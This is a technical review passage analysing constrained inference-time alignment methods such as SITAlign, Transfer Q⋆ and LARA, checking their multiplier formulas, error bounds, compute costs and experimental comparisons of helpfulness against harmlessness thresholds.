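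This correction makes a single rollout much noisier. In the example, one rollout gives an estimate of 0 four times in five and 3.24 otherwise, neither of which is near 0.65. W must also be estimated, because it differs between candidates and leaving it out would distort the comparison. Estimating it takes many completions of each fragment, but the published algorithm uses a single rollout and gives no procedure for W. An estimate of W from that one rollout would equal the exponential itself, so w would always be 1 and the indirect form would reduce to the direct one.

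Chakraborty and colleagues nevertheless found a benefit from the indirect form when they altered the final layer of a reward model so that no tuned model matched it. The indirect form achieved the highest average reward of the methods they tried, and the direct form did poorly.

### Whose continuation satisfies the threshold

SITAlign uses a separate tuned model for each reward. Helpfulness values come from completions by a model tuned for helpfulness, and harmlessness values come from completions by one tuned for harmlessness, but neither model writes the actual response.

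This can make a threshold easier to satisfy than it should be. Given the earlier fragment "You can stop taking the tablets", a model tuned for harmlessness would probably add "once your doctor agrees", so the fragment gets a high harmlessness value and clears the threshold. The multiplier is then zero, and the next token is chosen for helpfulness alone. When that token is evaluated, the harmless model again supplies a safe ending, so the threshold again has no effect. The multiplier becomes positive only when even the harmless model can't reliably complete the text safely, and by then the available tokens may not differ much in harmlessness.

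The experiments may have avoided this problem. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* lists only one baseline model for each experiment, tuned for the primary objective, which suggests that the same model also generated the completions for the constrained score. The paper describes both forms of Transfer Q⋆ but does not state which one the experiments used for which reward.

### Learned scorers as an alternative

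Mudgal and colleagues avoid rollouts during generation by using their value network, which they call a prefix scorer. One call to the scorer per token gives values for the whole vocabulary, so the choice needn't be limited to ten candidates. SITAlign's loop could use such scorers in step 2, one for each reward.

The drawback is that the scorers are less accurate than the reward model. Mudgal and colleagues tested both on held-out pairs of complete responses that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward model agreed with people's choices 71% of the time, and both versions of the scorer agreed 63% of the time. Steering token by token with the scorers improved helpfulness and harmlessness only slightly. Choosing among blocks of several tokens worked much better, and longer blocks gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, up to 32 tokens, the longest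 tested. A single token usually changes the expected score only a little, so errors in the scorer can easily hide the difference.

Rollouts introduce a different error, because the score of a single completion is noisy. Suppose all ten candidates have the same true harmlessness, and each is scored on one completion, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the ten scores will be 7.7 points too high on average. A strong tilt favours that candidate, so the estimates can satisfy the threshold when the true values do not. More rollouts per candidate would reduce the error, but the computation would grow in proportion.

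No published comparison shows which approach is better. Chakraborty and colleagues compared Transfer Q⋆ with Controlled Decoding, the method of Mudgal and colleagues, but they had no access to its code and ran an approximation without the trained scorer. GPT-4 rated the Transfer Q⋆ responses at least as good as the approximation's on 65% to 67% of 300 prompts from each of three datasets.

### The price of a 200-token answer

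Neither the running time of SITAlign nor the number of rollouts per candidate appears in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, but we can estimate the cost. Assume that

- there are ten candidates at each position and two reward models,
- each reward needs its own rollout, and each candidate gets one rollout per reward, as in the Transfer Q⋆ algorithm,
- every rollout runs until the response is 200 tokens long.

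A rollout for a candidate at position t then has 200 − t tokens. One rollout at every position takes 200·199/2 = 19,900 tokens in total, and 20 rollouts at every position take 398,000. SITAlign therefore generates nearly 2,000 tokens for each one it keeps. It also needs 4,000 reward-model evaluations of complete responses.

| Method | Tokens generated for a 200-token answer |
|---|---|
| Baseline model alone | 200 |
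| Best-of-20 | 4,000 |
| SITAlign, both reward models scoring the same rollout | 199,200 |
| SITAlign, a separate rollout for each reward | 398,200 |

The total grows with the square of the response length. The experiments allowed responses of up to 2,048 tokens, and a response that long would take about 42 million rollout tokens under the same assumptions. Running the 20 rollouts for each position in parallel reduces the waiting time but not the computation. Even then, the language model has to generate about 20,100 tokens one after another for a 200-token answer, roughly 100 times as many as in ordinary decoding.

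Finding the multipliers takes little computation by comparison. Chehade and colleagues use a closed-form approximation because, they argue, an iterative search would take too much computation during generation. But with one secondary score and ten candidates, each step of a search requires only ten exponentials. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), which modifies the reward that guides decoding, reports that solving a different one-variable equation by bisection at every token took about 0.03 seconds for a 128-token response. The average response took 14.05 seconds under ARGS, the decoder it modified. The search would take an even smaller share of the total time in SITAlign, whose rollouts make it far slower than ARGS.

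A more promising way to save computation is to steer less often. At many positions the language model is almost certain of the next token, so a moderate tilt changes nothing. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) intervenes only at high-entropy tokens, where the model spreads its probability over several options. Combined with best-of-N, it matched or exceeded the quality of ordinary best-of-N with fewer runs of the language model, though it needs extra memory for a value model. If SITAlign steered at one position in five, evenly spaced, its 398,000 rollout tokens would fall to about 80,000, but the thresholds would no longer apply at every token.

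### Three evaluations

SITAlign's algorithm uses "target reward" for r_1, the score to be maximised, but its experiments use the term for the score with the threshold and call the maximised score the "baseline reward". The experiments' usage matches Transfer Q⋆, where the baseline reward is the one the available model is already aligned with. Running the algorithm with the experiments' labels would maximise harmlessness and put a threshold on helpfulness, instead of the reverse.

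| Dataset | Baseline model | Maximised | Held to a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Zephyr-7B-β | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
| Anthropic-HH | MPT-7B-Chat | Helpfulness | Humour |
| Summarize-from-Feedback | Minotaur-7B | Summary quality | Faithfulness |

All three baseline models have about seven billion parameters. The first two datasets contain conversational prompts, and the third contains texts to summarise. Chehade and colleagues compared SITAlign with MOD and with ARGS-style decoding. For each prompt, GPT-4 scored each method's response and the baseline model's response from 1 to 10, on one quality at a time. The win-tie rate is the share of prompts on which the method scored at least as high as the baseline model.

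On PKU-SafeRLHF, SITAlign's win-tie rate for helpfulness exceeded MOD's by 22.3%. With the threshold on humour, the gain in helpfulness was about 10%, and SITAlign also beat MOD on summary quality. MOD had the higher win-tie rate on the constrained quality in these comparisons. The 22.3% could be a difference in percentage points or a relative increase. If MOD's rate were 50%, SITAlign's would be 72.3% in the first case and about 61% in the second.

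Chehade and colleagues illustrate the difference in style with a question about tools for dismembering a body. MOD refused and asked the user not to pose violent questions. SITAlign also refused, then suggested consulting a funeral director or medical examiner about lawful ways to deal with human remains.

### A threshold set at a 50% win-tie rate

The experiments set the threshold so that SITAlign had a 50% win-tie rate on the constrained quality. The threshold was −12 for harmlessness and −0.5 for humour on the reward models' scales. SITAlign's 50% rate is therefore not independent evidence that it enforces thresholds.

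A rate of 50% is also a low standard, because ties count in the method's favour. If GPT-4 gave equal harmlessness scores on 20% of the prompts, SITAlign scored higher than the baseline model on only 30% of them and lower on 50%. With the same share of ties, two copies of the same model would have a rate of 60%. By this measure SITAlign was at best as harmless as the model it started from, and less harmless if there were any ties. A lower score does not mean a response was harmful, since GPT-4 may have given one response a 9 and the other an 8.

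Chehade and colleagues also varied the thresholds in the first two evaluations. A higher threshold raised the win-tie rate for the constrained quality slightly and lowered it for helpfulness. Beyond some point the constrained quality stopped improving, and they take this as a sign that reaching a threshold is enough. But the same pattern would appear if the threshold exceeded what any mixture of the ten candidates could achieve, because raising it further could not improve the response.

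The threshold applies to the expected reward-model score at each token, but the reported results are GPT-4 judgements of complete responses. They do not directly measure constraint violations, either how often the expected score fell below −12 during generation or how many finished responses scored below it.

When GPT-4 judges the quality of summaries, its instructions list accuracy as a criterion, so the maximised score partly includes the faithfulness that the threshold is meant to protect. The printed prompt for judging faithfulness has places for the two summaries but none for the source text. Perhaps the paper left that part of the prompt out, since GPT-4 could not judge faithfulness without the source.

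The paper also reports greedy decoding for "all baselines". If SITAlign itself always took the most probable candidate, it would have skipped the random draw in step 5 and lost the averaging that makes the constraint hold. RMOD has the same problem.

### What a fairer comparison would need

The main weakness of the comparison with MOD is that the two methods balanced helpfulness and harmlessness differently. SITAlign was more helpful and MOD did better on harmlessness, as one would expect if MOD simply gave harmlessness more weight. Because MOD's results depend heavily on its weights, a fair test would adjust them until MOD also had a 50% win-tie rate for harmlessness, and then compare helpfulness. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* reports no such adjustment.

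The methods also used very different amounts of computation. MOD generates no rollouts, so an advantage for SITAlign could come from its changing multipliers or simply from looking ahead. Running the same rollouts with a fixed multiplier would distinguish the two explanations. This test would be fairly easy to set up, because Chittepu and colleagues designed their method so that any decoder can use its combined score.

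Best-of-N is another missing baseline. The 398,200 tokens estimated above would be enough to generate 1,991 responses of 200 tokens each. A user could discard those with a harmlessness score below −12 and keep the most helpful of the rest. If at least one response passed, the threshold would hold for the response the user receives, according to the reward model, rather than only for an average over possible next tokens. The usual upper bound on this procedure's KL divergence is log 1,991 − 1 ≈ 6.6. Mudgal and colleagues restricted their experiments to values below 10 because they expected significant overfitting to the reward beyond that.

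Settling these questions would require rerunning the experiments. The datasets and language models are public, but *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* does not link to any code, and as of October 2026 there appears to be no public implementation or independent replication. Anyone rerunning the experiments would have to choose the number of rollouts, the KL coefficient and the form of Transfer Q⋆ for the constrained score.

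## SITAlign's multiplier formula and error bounds, checked

SITAlign computes its multipliers at every token with a single formula instead of searching for the minimum of the dual function. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* also contains two theorems that bound how far SITAlign falls short of the exact solution. The full derivation and the proofs, in the appendix of the preprint revised on 31 May 2025, contain several slips, some of which the conference version may have corrected.

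In the three-token example, the formula gives a multiplier less than a third of the correct value. The theorems do not bound the resulting constraint violation, although a simple bound exists for a single token.

### From the dual function to a formula

The exact multipliers minimise

g(λ) = β·log Z(λ) − Σ_i λ_i·b_i

over non-negative λ_i. Write E_0 for an average under the next-token distribution before any tilting. Then Z(λ) is the E_0-average of exp( (λ_1·Q_1 + Σ_i λ_i·Q_i)/β ), where the weight λ_1 of the primary score always equals 1.

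Chehade and colleagues approximate Z by a parabola that matches its value, slope and curvature at λ = 0. Every exponent is zero at that point, so Z = 1. The slope in the direction of λ_i is E_0[Q_i]/β, and the curvature for a pair of multipliers is E_0[Q_i·Q_j]/β². The appendix then puts the parabola in place of the whole term β·log Z, solves for the point where the slope of the result is zero, and changes any negative multiplier to zero. With one secondary score this gives

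λ_2 = max{ 0, (b_2 − E_0[Q_2]/β) / (E_0[Q_2²]/β²) },

or simply (b_2 − E_0[Q_2]) / E_0[Q_2²] when β = 1 and the threshold is not yet met.

In the three-token example, E_0[Q_2] = 0.35 and E_0[Q_2²] = 0.3·0.25 + 0.2·1 = 0.275. The formula gives λ_2 = 0.15/0.275 ≈ 0.545, while the correct multiplier is 1.916. With the formula's multiplier, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.577, 0.276 and 0.147, so expected Q_2 is 0.285, below the threshold of 0.5. With the reference probabilities reversed, as in the earlier comparison of two states, E_0[Q_2] is 0.65 and the formula gives zero. The correct multiplier is 0.084, but using zero violates the constraint by only 0.014.

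The printed formula includes an entry for the primary score in the vector of multipliers, although that score has a fixed weight and no threshold. Leaving the entry out gives the 0.545 above. Solving for both multipliers together, with a threshold of zero for the primary score, gives a λ_2 of 0.885 and an expected Q_2 of 0.333, but λ_1 comes out at −1.25 and the algorithm would have to reset it to 1. Setting λ_1 to 1 before solving gives a λ_2 of 0.273 and an expected Q_2 of 0.250. Under all three readings, the expected Q_2 is at least 0.167 below the threshold.

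### What each shortcut costs

Expanding around λ = 0 removes the primary score along with the secondary ones, so the formula for λ_2 doesn't contain Q_1. This is harmless if the Q_1 values differ little across candidate tokens relative to β, because tilting by Q_1 then barely changes the distribution. In the example, however, that tilt lowers expected Q_2 from 0.35 to 0.218, so the shortfall to correct is 0.282 instead of 0.15. If all the Q_1 values were ten times as large, the correct multiplier would be 10.9, but the formula would still give 0.545.

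The formula can also give too large a multiplier. Suppose Q_1 equals Q_2 for every token. Tilting by Q_1 alone then raises expected Q_2 to 0.514, which meets the threshold without any multiplier, but the formula again gives 0.545.

Dropping the logarithm changes the curvature. At zero, the curvature of log Z is proportional to the variance, E_0[Q_2²] − E_0[Q_2]², while that of Z is proportional to E_0[Q_2²], which is larger unless the average score is zero. Shifting all the scores and the threshold by the same constant therefore changes the multiplier the formula gives, even though the constraint stays the same.

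This matters for SITAlign's harmlessness scores, which can be far below zero. Suppose β = 1, all candidates are equally helpful, and their harmlessness scores are roughly normal with mean −15 and standard deviation 3. Raising the average to the threshold of −12 takes a multiplier of 3/9 ≈ 0.33. The formula gives 3/234 ≈ 0.013, which raises the average only to about −14.9. If the experiments used the raw scores, this small multiplier could help explain why higher thresholds changed the harmlessness win-tie rate only slightly. A simple remedy is to subtract the average score from all the scores and from the threshold before applying the formula.

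The appendix also drops the factor β in front of the logarithm. With β included, the solution would be β·(b_2 − E_0[Q_2]) / E_0[Q_2²]. The printed version compares b_2 with E_0[Q_2]/β, which makes sense only when β = 1. In the example, at β = 0.5, E_0[Q_2]/β is 0.7, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the formula returns zero. With that multiplier, expected Q_2 is 0.129, and the correct multiplier would be 1.458. At β = 2, the formula gives 4.73, but the correct value is 2.83.

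Changing a negative multiplier to zero is exact for a parabola in one multiplier, because when the lowest point is to the left of zero, the best permitted value is zero. SITAlign's experiments had one threshold each, so this step added no error to them.

With several thresholds, the step can leave the other multipliers wrong. Suppose two secondary scores each have an average of zero and a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.8, their shortfalls are 1 and 0.5, and β = 1. Solving the two equations gives multipliers of 1.667 and −0.833, and the step changes these to 1.667 and 0. But among non-negative multipliers, the parabola is lowest at 1 and 0, because a multiplier of 1 on the first score already raises the second by about 0.8, more than the 0.5 it needs. The step is harmless if the solution has no negative entries, or if the average product E_0[Q_i·Q_j] is zero for every pair of scores.

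### Newton's method on the true dual

A better approximation keeps the logarithm and the primary score, and fits the parabola to g itself. Newton's method moves to the lowest point of this parabola, fits a new one there, and repeats. With one secondary score, each step replaces λ_2 by

λ_2 + β·(b_2 − E[Q_2]) / Var(Q_2),

where the average and the variance are those of the current tilt. The table starts from the printed formula and corrects one error at a time. All the Newton steps begin at λ_2 = 0.

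| Calculation | λ_2 | Expected Q_2 | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SITAlign's formula | 0.545 | 0.285 | 0.215 |
| The same, with the variance in place of E_0[Q_2²] | 0.984 | 0.348 | 0.152 |
| One Newton step | 2.562 | 0.608 | none |
| Two Newton steps | 1.893 | 0.496 | 0.004 |
| Three Newton steps | 1.916 | 0.500 | below 0.0001 |

A single Newton step meets the threshold but overshoots it, leaving the objective at 0.190 instead of the optimal 0.430. The overshoot occurs because the variance of Q_2 grows as λ_2 rises from zero. A second step corrects nearly all of the overshoot.

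A search like this can use the same small table of action values throughout, because SITAlign completes its rollouts, using fixed tuned models, before it computes any multiplier. The search would take as much computation as Chehade and colleagues argue if every trial multiplier required new rollouts. Their equations suggest that new rollouts are needed, since the action values in the dual function are those of the policy that the multipliers produce.

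Even with five secondary scores, each step would require only ten exponentials, a few hundred multiplications and solving five linear equations, whereas one pass through a seven-billion-parameter model takes about 14 billion operations. The closed formula needs the same table and also requires solving five linear equations, so it saves almost no computation.

Newton's method needs a safeguard. If the Q_1 values in the example were ten times as large, token A would start with a probability of 99.6%, and the variance of Q_2 would be about 0.001. The first step would go to λ_2 ≈ 488, far beyond the correct 10.9, where the variance is so close to zero that the next step would be enormous. Bisection avoids this. Starting from the interval between 0 and 64, it finds the multiplier to within 0.001 in 16 halvings. A program can also take Newton steps as long as they stay inside the interval and halve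 the interval otherwise.

### What the theorems measure

For Transfer Q⋆, Chakraborty and colleagues measure the loss in expected reward. Chehade and colleagues use the Lagrangian instead, because their problem has constraints as well as an objective. With the optimal multipliers λ*, the exact solution π* maximizes L(π,λ*) over all policies, including those that break the constraints.

The resulting gap is a sensible measure of overall error, but it does not show whether a policy meets the thresholds. In the example, a multiplier of 1 produces a policy with a gap of 0.068 and a violation of 0.15, while a multiplier of 3 produces one with a larger gap, 0.093, but no violation.

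### Theorem 5.1: loss with a known multiplier

Theorem 5.1 assumes that SITAlign knows λ*. Its first part states that

L(π*,λ*) − L(π_Alg,λ*) ≤ β_BL·KL(ρ*‖ρ_ref) − β·h.

Here π_Alg is SITAlign's policy, and ρ* is now the distribution over whole responses that π* produces. As before, β_BL is the KL coefficient from the baseline model's training (α in the preprint). The term h is SITAlign's expected KL divergence from the baseline model, summed over tokens.

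The bound is small if β_BL is small or if the exact solution stays close to the reference model. Chehade and colleagues also suggest choosing β to maximize β·h. But β is part of the Lagrangian, so changing it changes the problem as well as the bound.

The right-hand side is the same as in the Transfer Q⋆ bound. To derive it, the appendix refers to the proof by Chakraborty and colleagues and replaces their single reward with the combined reward r_1 + Σ_i λ_i*·r_i. With that replacement, the proof requires a model tuned for the combined reward, but SITAlign's baseline model is tuned only for the primary reward. Even with such a model, the proof would cover only the average reward, whereas the Lagrangian also subtracts a KL penalty.

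A one-token example shows that the inequality can fail. A, B and C are complete responses, so the action values are the rewards, and β = 1 and λ* = 1.916 as before. The baseline model is the reference model tuned for Q_1 with β_BL = 0.1, and it writes A 99.6% of the time. SITAlign applies the correct multiplier but still writes A 99.4% of the time, and expected Q_2 is only 0.003.

The Lagrangian gap in this case is 1.04. The KL divergence of π* from the reference model is 0.070, so the theorem would limit the gap to 0.1·0.070 = 0.007. The multiplier of 1.916 is right for a decoder that tilts the reference model, as in the stated problem, but SITAlign tilts the tuned model and needs a much larger multiplier.

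### Theorem 5.1: distance from the reference model

The second part of the theorem limits how far SITAlign's distribution over whole responses, ρ_Alg, can move from the reference model. For rewards between 0 and r_max, and responses of T tokens, it states that

KL(ρ_Alg‖ρ_ref) ≤ (1/β_BL + T/β)·Λ·r_max.

Λ is an upper limit on the Euclidean norm of the multiplier vector. Large values of β_BL and β keep the bound small.

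The theorem has T/β, but its proof in the appendix arrives at 1/(β·T). With β = 1 and T = 200 tokens, the theorem's expression equals 200 and the proof's equals 0.005. The theorem agrees with the single-reward bound of Chakraborty and colleagues, which also grows with T. The proof's version would imply that a longer response allows less movement, which a simple case contradicts.

Suppose a 200-token response earns a reward of 1 if its first token is X and 0 otherwise, and the reference model writes X half the time. There are no secondary scores, so Λ = 1. Let β_BL = 100 and β = 1. The decoder raises the probability of X to 0.733 and leaves the other 199 tokens alone, so the KL divergence is 0.113. The limit with 1/(β·T) would be 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.015.

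The factor T/β comes from summing a per-token bound over T tokens. At each token, the tilt can raise the logarithm of a token's probability by at most its combined score divided by β. The combined score is at most (1 + Σ_i λ_i)·r_max, so T tokens contribute at most T·(1 + Σ_i λ_i)·r_max/β, where Σ_i λ_i is the largest sum of multipliers at any token. Training the baseline model for the primary reward adds at most r_max/β_BL. This argument also holds for estimated action values, provided they stay between 0 and r_max.

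The preprint's constant is slightly too small because the proof assumes the size of the reward vector is at most r_max. If each of N rewards can reach r_max, the size of the vector can reach √N·r_max. The missing factor is 1.41 for two rewards and 3.16 for ten.

Λ also has to include the primary score's weight of 1. Chehade and colleagues remark that Λ = 0 when no constraint is active. The theorem would then imply that SITAlign has the same output distribution as the reference model, even though it still favours outputs with a higher primary reward.

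Even after these repairs, the bound is too loose to be useful. If we shift SITAlign's harmlessness scores to run from 0 to 36 and assume that helpfulness covers the same range, then with β = 1, 200 tokens and no active constraint, the bound on the KL divergence is above 7,200. Forcing the model to write a text in which every token had a probability of one in 100,000 would produce a divergence of only about 2,300.

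### Theorem 5.2: the cost of a wrong multiplier

Theorem 5.2 addresses the error from the approximate multipliers, λ_Alg. It states that

L(π_Alg,λ*) − L(π_Alg,λ_Alg) ≤ Λ·(β·L_log·L_Z + b_max).

L_log and L_Z are upper bounds on the slopes of the logarithm and of Z over the relevant ranges, and b_max is the largest threshold. The proof assumes that the multipliers and Z stay within bounded ranges, so that L_log and L_Z exist. The theorem's bound is small when Λ, β·L_log·L_Z and the thresholds are small.

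The proof replaces the two Lagrangians with the dual values g(λ*) and g(λ_Alg). When the action values are exact, g(λ*) − g(λ_Alg) cannot be positive because λ* minimises g, so zero is a tighter upper bound than the one in the theorem.

A low value of this difference doesn't mean the multiplier is good either. In the example, the formula's multiplier of 0.545 gives 0.430 − 0.583 = −0.153. A multiplier of zero gives a lower value, −0.290, even though it violates the constraint by more.

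The useful quantity is the same difference with its sign reversed, g(λ_Alg) − g(λ*), and similar steps in the proof would bound it too. That bound is proportional to the distance between λ_Alg and λ* until the last step, which replaces the distance with Λ, the upper limit on the size of the multipliers. A better approximation therefore does not reduce the bound, which is the same for SITAlign's formula as for three Newton steps.

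In the example, the theorem's bound is much larger than the actual difference of 0.153. Even with Λ set to 1.916, the size of the correct multiplier, the bound is about 2.8. In practice Λ has to be larger, because nobody knows the correct multiplier in advance.

The appendix uses Slater's condition to estimate Λ. If some policy clears every threshold by at least s, the optimal multipliers add up to at most (g(0) − f)/s, where f is that policy's objective value. The policy that always picks C clears the threshold by 0.5 and has f = −1.609, so the estimate is (0.720 + 1.609)/0.5 ≈ 4.66. With this estimate, the bound in Theorem 5.2 rises to about 56, mainly because the slope of Z grows exponentially with the multiplier.

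Several details of the proof also need correction when there is more than one threshold:

- The appendix defines s with the wrong sign. With one threshold a second sign error cancels it, but with several the formula uses the threshold with the most slack, when it should use the one with the least.
- The size of the threshold vector can exceed b_max, by a factor of up to √(N−1) for N − 1 thresholds.
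- Two non-negative vectors of size Λ can be up to √2·Λ apart, and the proof allows only Λ.

A negative threshold causes a problem even when it is the only threshold. Putting SITAlign's harmlessness threshold of −12 into the theorem would lower the bound and might make it negative. The proof requires the absolute value, 12.

A bound that depends on the multiplier error is easy to derive. Let R_i be the difference between the highest and lowest Q_i among the candidate tokens. The variance of Q_i cannot exceed R_i²/4, so the curvature of g is at most R_i²/(4β). If there is one constraint and its correct multiplier is positive, the slope of g at λ* is zero and

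g(λ_Alg) − g(λ*) ≤ R_i²·(λ_Alg − λ*)² / (8β).

For the formula's multiplier this gives 0.235, fairly close to the actual 0.153. After two Newton steps the limit is below 0.0001.

### A bound on the violation at one token

When the action values are exact, the Lagrangian gap at a single token also bounds the constraint violation. This result follows from standard facts, though *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* does not include it.

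The first step applies the KL identity behind the tilted distribution to the combined score Q_1 + Σ_i λ_i*·Q_i. For any policy π,

L(π,λ*) = g(λ*) − β·KL(π‖π*).

Strong duality makes g(λ*) equal to L(π*,λ*), so the gap is exactly β·KL(π‖π*).

The second step uses Pinsker's inequality, which relates KL divergence to total variation distance. This distance is the amount of probability that we would have to move between tokens to turn one distribution into the other. Pinsker's inequality limits it to √(KL/2), and each unit of probability moved changes the average of Q_i by at most R_i. Since π* meets every threshold,

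violation of constraint i ≤ R_i·√( gap/(2β) ).

In the three-token example, R_2 = 1 and β = 1. The policy from SITAlign's formula has a Lagrangian gap of 0.142, so its violation can be at most √0.071 ≈ 0.27. The actual violation is 0.215. With several constraints, the same gap limits the violation of each one.

The square root makes small violations hard to guarantee. If harmlessness differs by 10 points between the best and worst candidates, guaranteeing a violation of no more than 1 point requires a gap of at most 0.02·β. A small violation doesn't imply a small gap, since a policy can exceed the threshold and still have a large gap.

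For a single constraint, the limit on the variance also bounds the violation caused by an error in the multiplier. Raising λ_i by a small amount raises expected Q_i by at most R_i²/(4β) times that amount, so a multiplier that is too low by d causes a violation of at most d·R_i²/(4β). In the example, this bound is 0.343 for SITAlign's formula and 0.006 after two Newton steps, while the actual violations are 0.215 and 0.004.

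These inequalities are mainly useful for analysing an algorithm in advance. During generation, SITAlign already has the table of action values, so it could compute the average of Q_i under its new distribution directly. If that average fell below the threshold, it could adjust the multiplier before drawing the token.

When the table contains noisy rollout estimates, the true violation can exceed the computed one by as much as the largest estimation error among the candidates, even with a perfect multiplier.

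## Lagrangian Reward Augmentation: one multiplier calibrated in advance

SITAlign computes new multipliers at every token. Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), which Chittepu and colleagues published in July 2026, computes one multiplier before generation starts and uses it for every prompt. The user sets a budget τ for average harm, and a calibration run converts the budget into the multiplier λ. The decoder then ranks text by r − λc, where r is a reward model's score for helpfulness and c is a cost model's score for harm.

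### The Safe RLHF problem

LARA takes its constrained problem from fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer trains a reward model on human comparisons and then adjusts the language model's weights so that its responses score higher on that reward model. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank each pair of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings.

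Their stated goal was that no response should have a cost above zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily ensure this for every possible response, so they limited the average cost instead. LARA keeps the limit on the average and writes the KL penalty into the objective:

maximise over π: E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

subject to: E[c(x,y)] ≤ τ

All the averages, including the KL term, run over prompts as well as responses.

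Safe RLHF alternates between two updates. One changes the language model to raise r − λc, and the other raises λ if the average cost is over budget and lowers it otherwise. Over three rounds of training, the share of responses that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. However, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet its budget. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes two related training algorithms and proves that they converge.

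### A dual with one unknown

With one constraint, the dual function depends on a single number:

g(λ) = β·E_x[ log Z_x(λ) ] + λ·τ

Z_x(λ) is the average of exp( (r − λc)/β ) over the reference model's responses to prompt x. The slope of g is τ minus the expected cost of the tilted policy. As before, the curvature is a variance divided by β, here averaged over prompts, so the expected cost never rises as λ increases.

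LARA uses this to find the multiplier by binary search:

1. Sample K responses from the reference model for each of n calibration prompts, and score them all with r and c.
2. For a trial value of λ, give each response the weight exp( (r − λc)/β ), and rescale the weights so that they sum to one for each prompt.
3. Compute the weighted average cost for each prompt, then average over prompts.
4. If the result is above τ, try a larger λ. If it is below τ, try a smaller one. Return to step 2 until the search has narrowed the range enough.
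5. Give the score r − λc to the decoder.

Once the responses are scored, the search takes almost no time because it reuses them for every trial value. Chittepu and colleagues used 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. To guard against differences between the calibration prompts and users' prompts, they repeated the search on 10,000 random resamples of the calibration set and took the 97.5th percentile of the multipliers. This took about two minutes.

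The earlier comparison of fixed and adaptive multipliers illustrates the result if A, B and C are complete responses, the two states are equally common prompts, and the cost is minus the harmlessness score. With a budget of −0.5, the search ends at λ = 1, the fixed multiplier that met the threshold on average but not at the first state.

### One-shot dualisation

The idea of solving the dual first is about two years older than LARA. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) used it to simplify fine-tuning. Safe RLHF has to keep adjusting the language model as λ changes, which takes a lot of compute and is often unstable. Huang and colleagues derived the same closed-form dual, minimised it on stored responses, and then fine-tuned the model once with the multiplier fixed.

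Huang and colleagues require the tuned model to be safer than the reference model by a chosen margin. In their main method, MoCAN, the fine-tuning stage labels one response in each pair as preferred, with a probability that depends on the difference between the responses' combined scores, and then trains the model on these artificial preferences by supervised learning. A variant called PeCAN needs no reward models because it infers the scores from the probabilities of separately tuned models, as MOD does. PeCAN did slightly worse than MoCAN, which they attribute to tuned models whose probabilities did not reflect the preferences accurately. MOD also assumes that the tuned models' probabilities reflect the preferences accurately.

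Huang and colleagues used a seven-billion-parameter Alpaca model and calculated the dual from 1,000 prompts with 128 responses each. This calculation on stored responses also predicts how much safer the tuned model will be. They fine-tuned models for a range of margins and measured improvements close to the predictions, so the constraints nearly held.

This success seems to conflict with a finding by Dai and colleagues, who trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. All seven models balanced helpfulness and harmlessness less well than the one trained with the adaptive multiplier. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the optimal multiplier gives the same solution as the constrained problem. The fixed-weight runs may have missed that value, since the only moderate weights were 1 and 2, or the difference may come from the training process. MoCAN's results support the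 view that the right fixed weight can work. When GPT-4 judged the responses, MoCAN was the safest method at any given level of helpfulness, in a comparison that included a model trained with Safe RLHF.

Huang and colleagues also varied the amount of stored data and found that the multiplier stabilized with about 600 prompts. With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, it was too large, especially for strict margins. This is probably because a small sample contains few responses with very low cost, so it takes a larger weight to bring the average down. LARA uses 20 responses per prompt, well below the 100 or so needed here.

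### How many samples the theorem requires

Chittepu and colleagues prove a bound on the error from calibrating with a finite sample. Suppose that r is always between −R and R, that c is between −C and C, and that the search covers the interval from 0 to Λ. Let λ* be the exact multiplier and λ̂ the estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|λ̂ − λ*| ≤ ε/μ

where μ is a lower limit on the curvature of g over the interval, and

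ε = 2C·√( 2·log(2(n+1)/δ)/n ) + C²Λ/(βn) + B_K

B_K = ( C·q + C·q²/2 )/√K, with q = exp( 2(R + ΛC)/β ).

The first two terms of ε shrink as the number of prompts n grows. The Monte Carlo term, B_K, comes from using K sampled responses instead of all possible ones. The theorem also requires ε to be smaller than μ times the distance from λ* to the nearer end of the interval.

The Monte Carlo term is very large even for small scores. With R = C = β = 1 and Λ = 2, q is e⁶ ≈ 403 and B_K is about 81,800/√K. The curvature is at most C²/β = 1, so μ is at most 1 too. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 in the multiplier would therefore take about 7 × 10¹¹ responses per prompt.

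The experiments used 20 responses per prompt, for which B_K would be about 18,300. This term is supposed to limit the error in the slope of g, which is never larger than 2 in absolute value. The number of prompts is much less of a problem, since with 2,000 prompts and δ = 0.05, the first two terms add up to 0.21.

The true scores make the bound worse. LARA's average cost reached −4.5 in one experiment, so C must be at least 4.5. If R and C were both 5, with β and Λ as before, B_K would be about 3 × 10²⁶/√K. The paper does not report the β used for calibration, so the exact value of B_K is unknown.

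Part of the problem is a loose step in the proof. It bounds the average *size* of the sampling error for a prompt, although the theorem needs only the average error, in which overestimates and underestimates largely cancel. To see how much this matters, let V be the weight exp( (r − λc)/β ) of one sampled response and c̄ the exact tilted cost. The error in the estimated cost is

( average of V·(c − c̄) over the K samples ) / ( average of V over the K samples ).

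The numerator is zero on average, so the estimate would have no bias if the denominator were constant. Bias arises only because the two vary together. Each varies by an amount proportional to 1/√K, so the bias is proportional to 1/K. Working this out gives a bound of C·q/K in place of B_K, or about 403/K in the example. Reducing the bound to 0.1 then takes about 4,000 responses per prompt instead of 7 × 10¹¹. With 20 responses the bound is still about 20, so even the improved theorem gives no guarantee for LARA's experiments.

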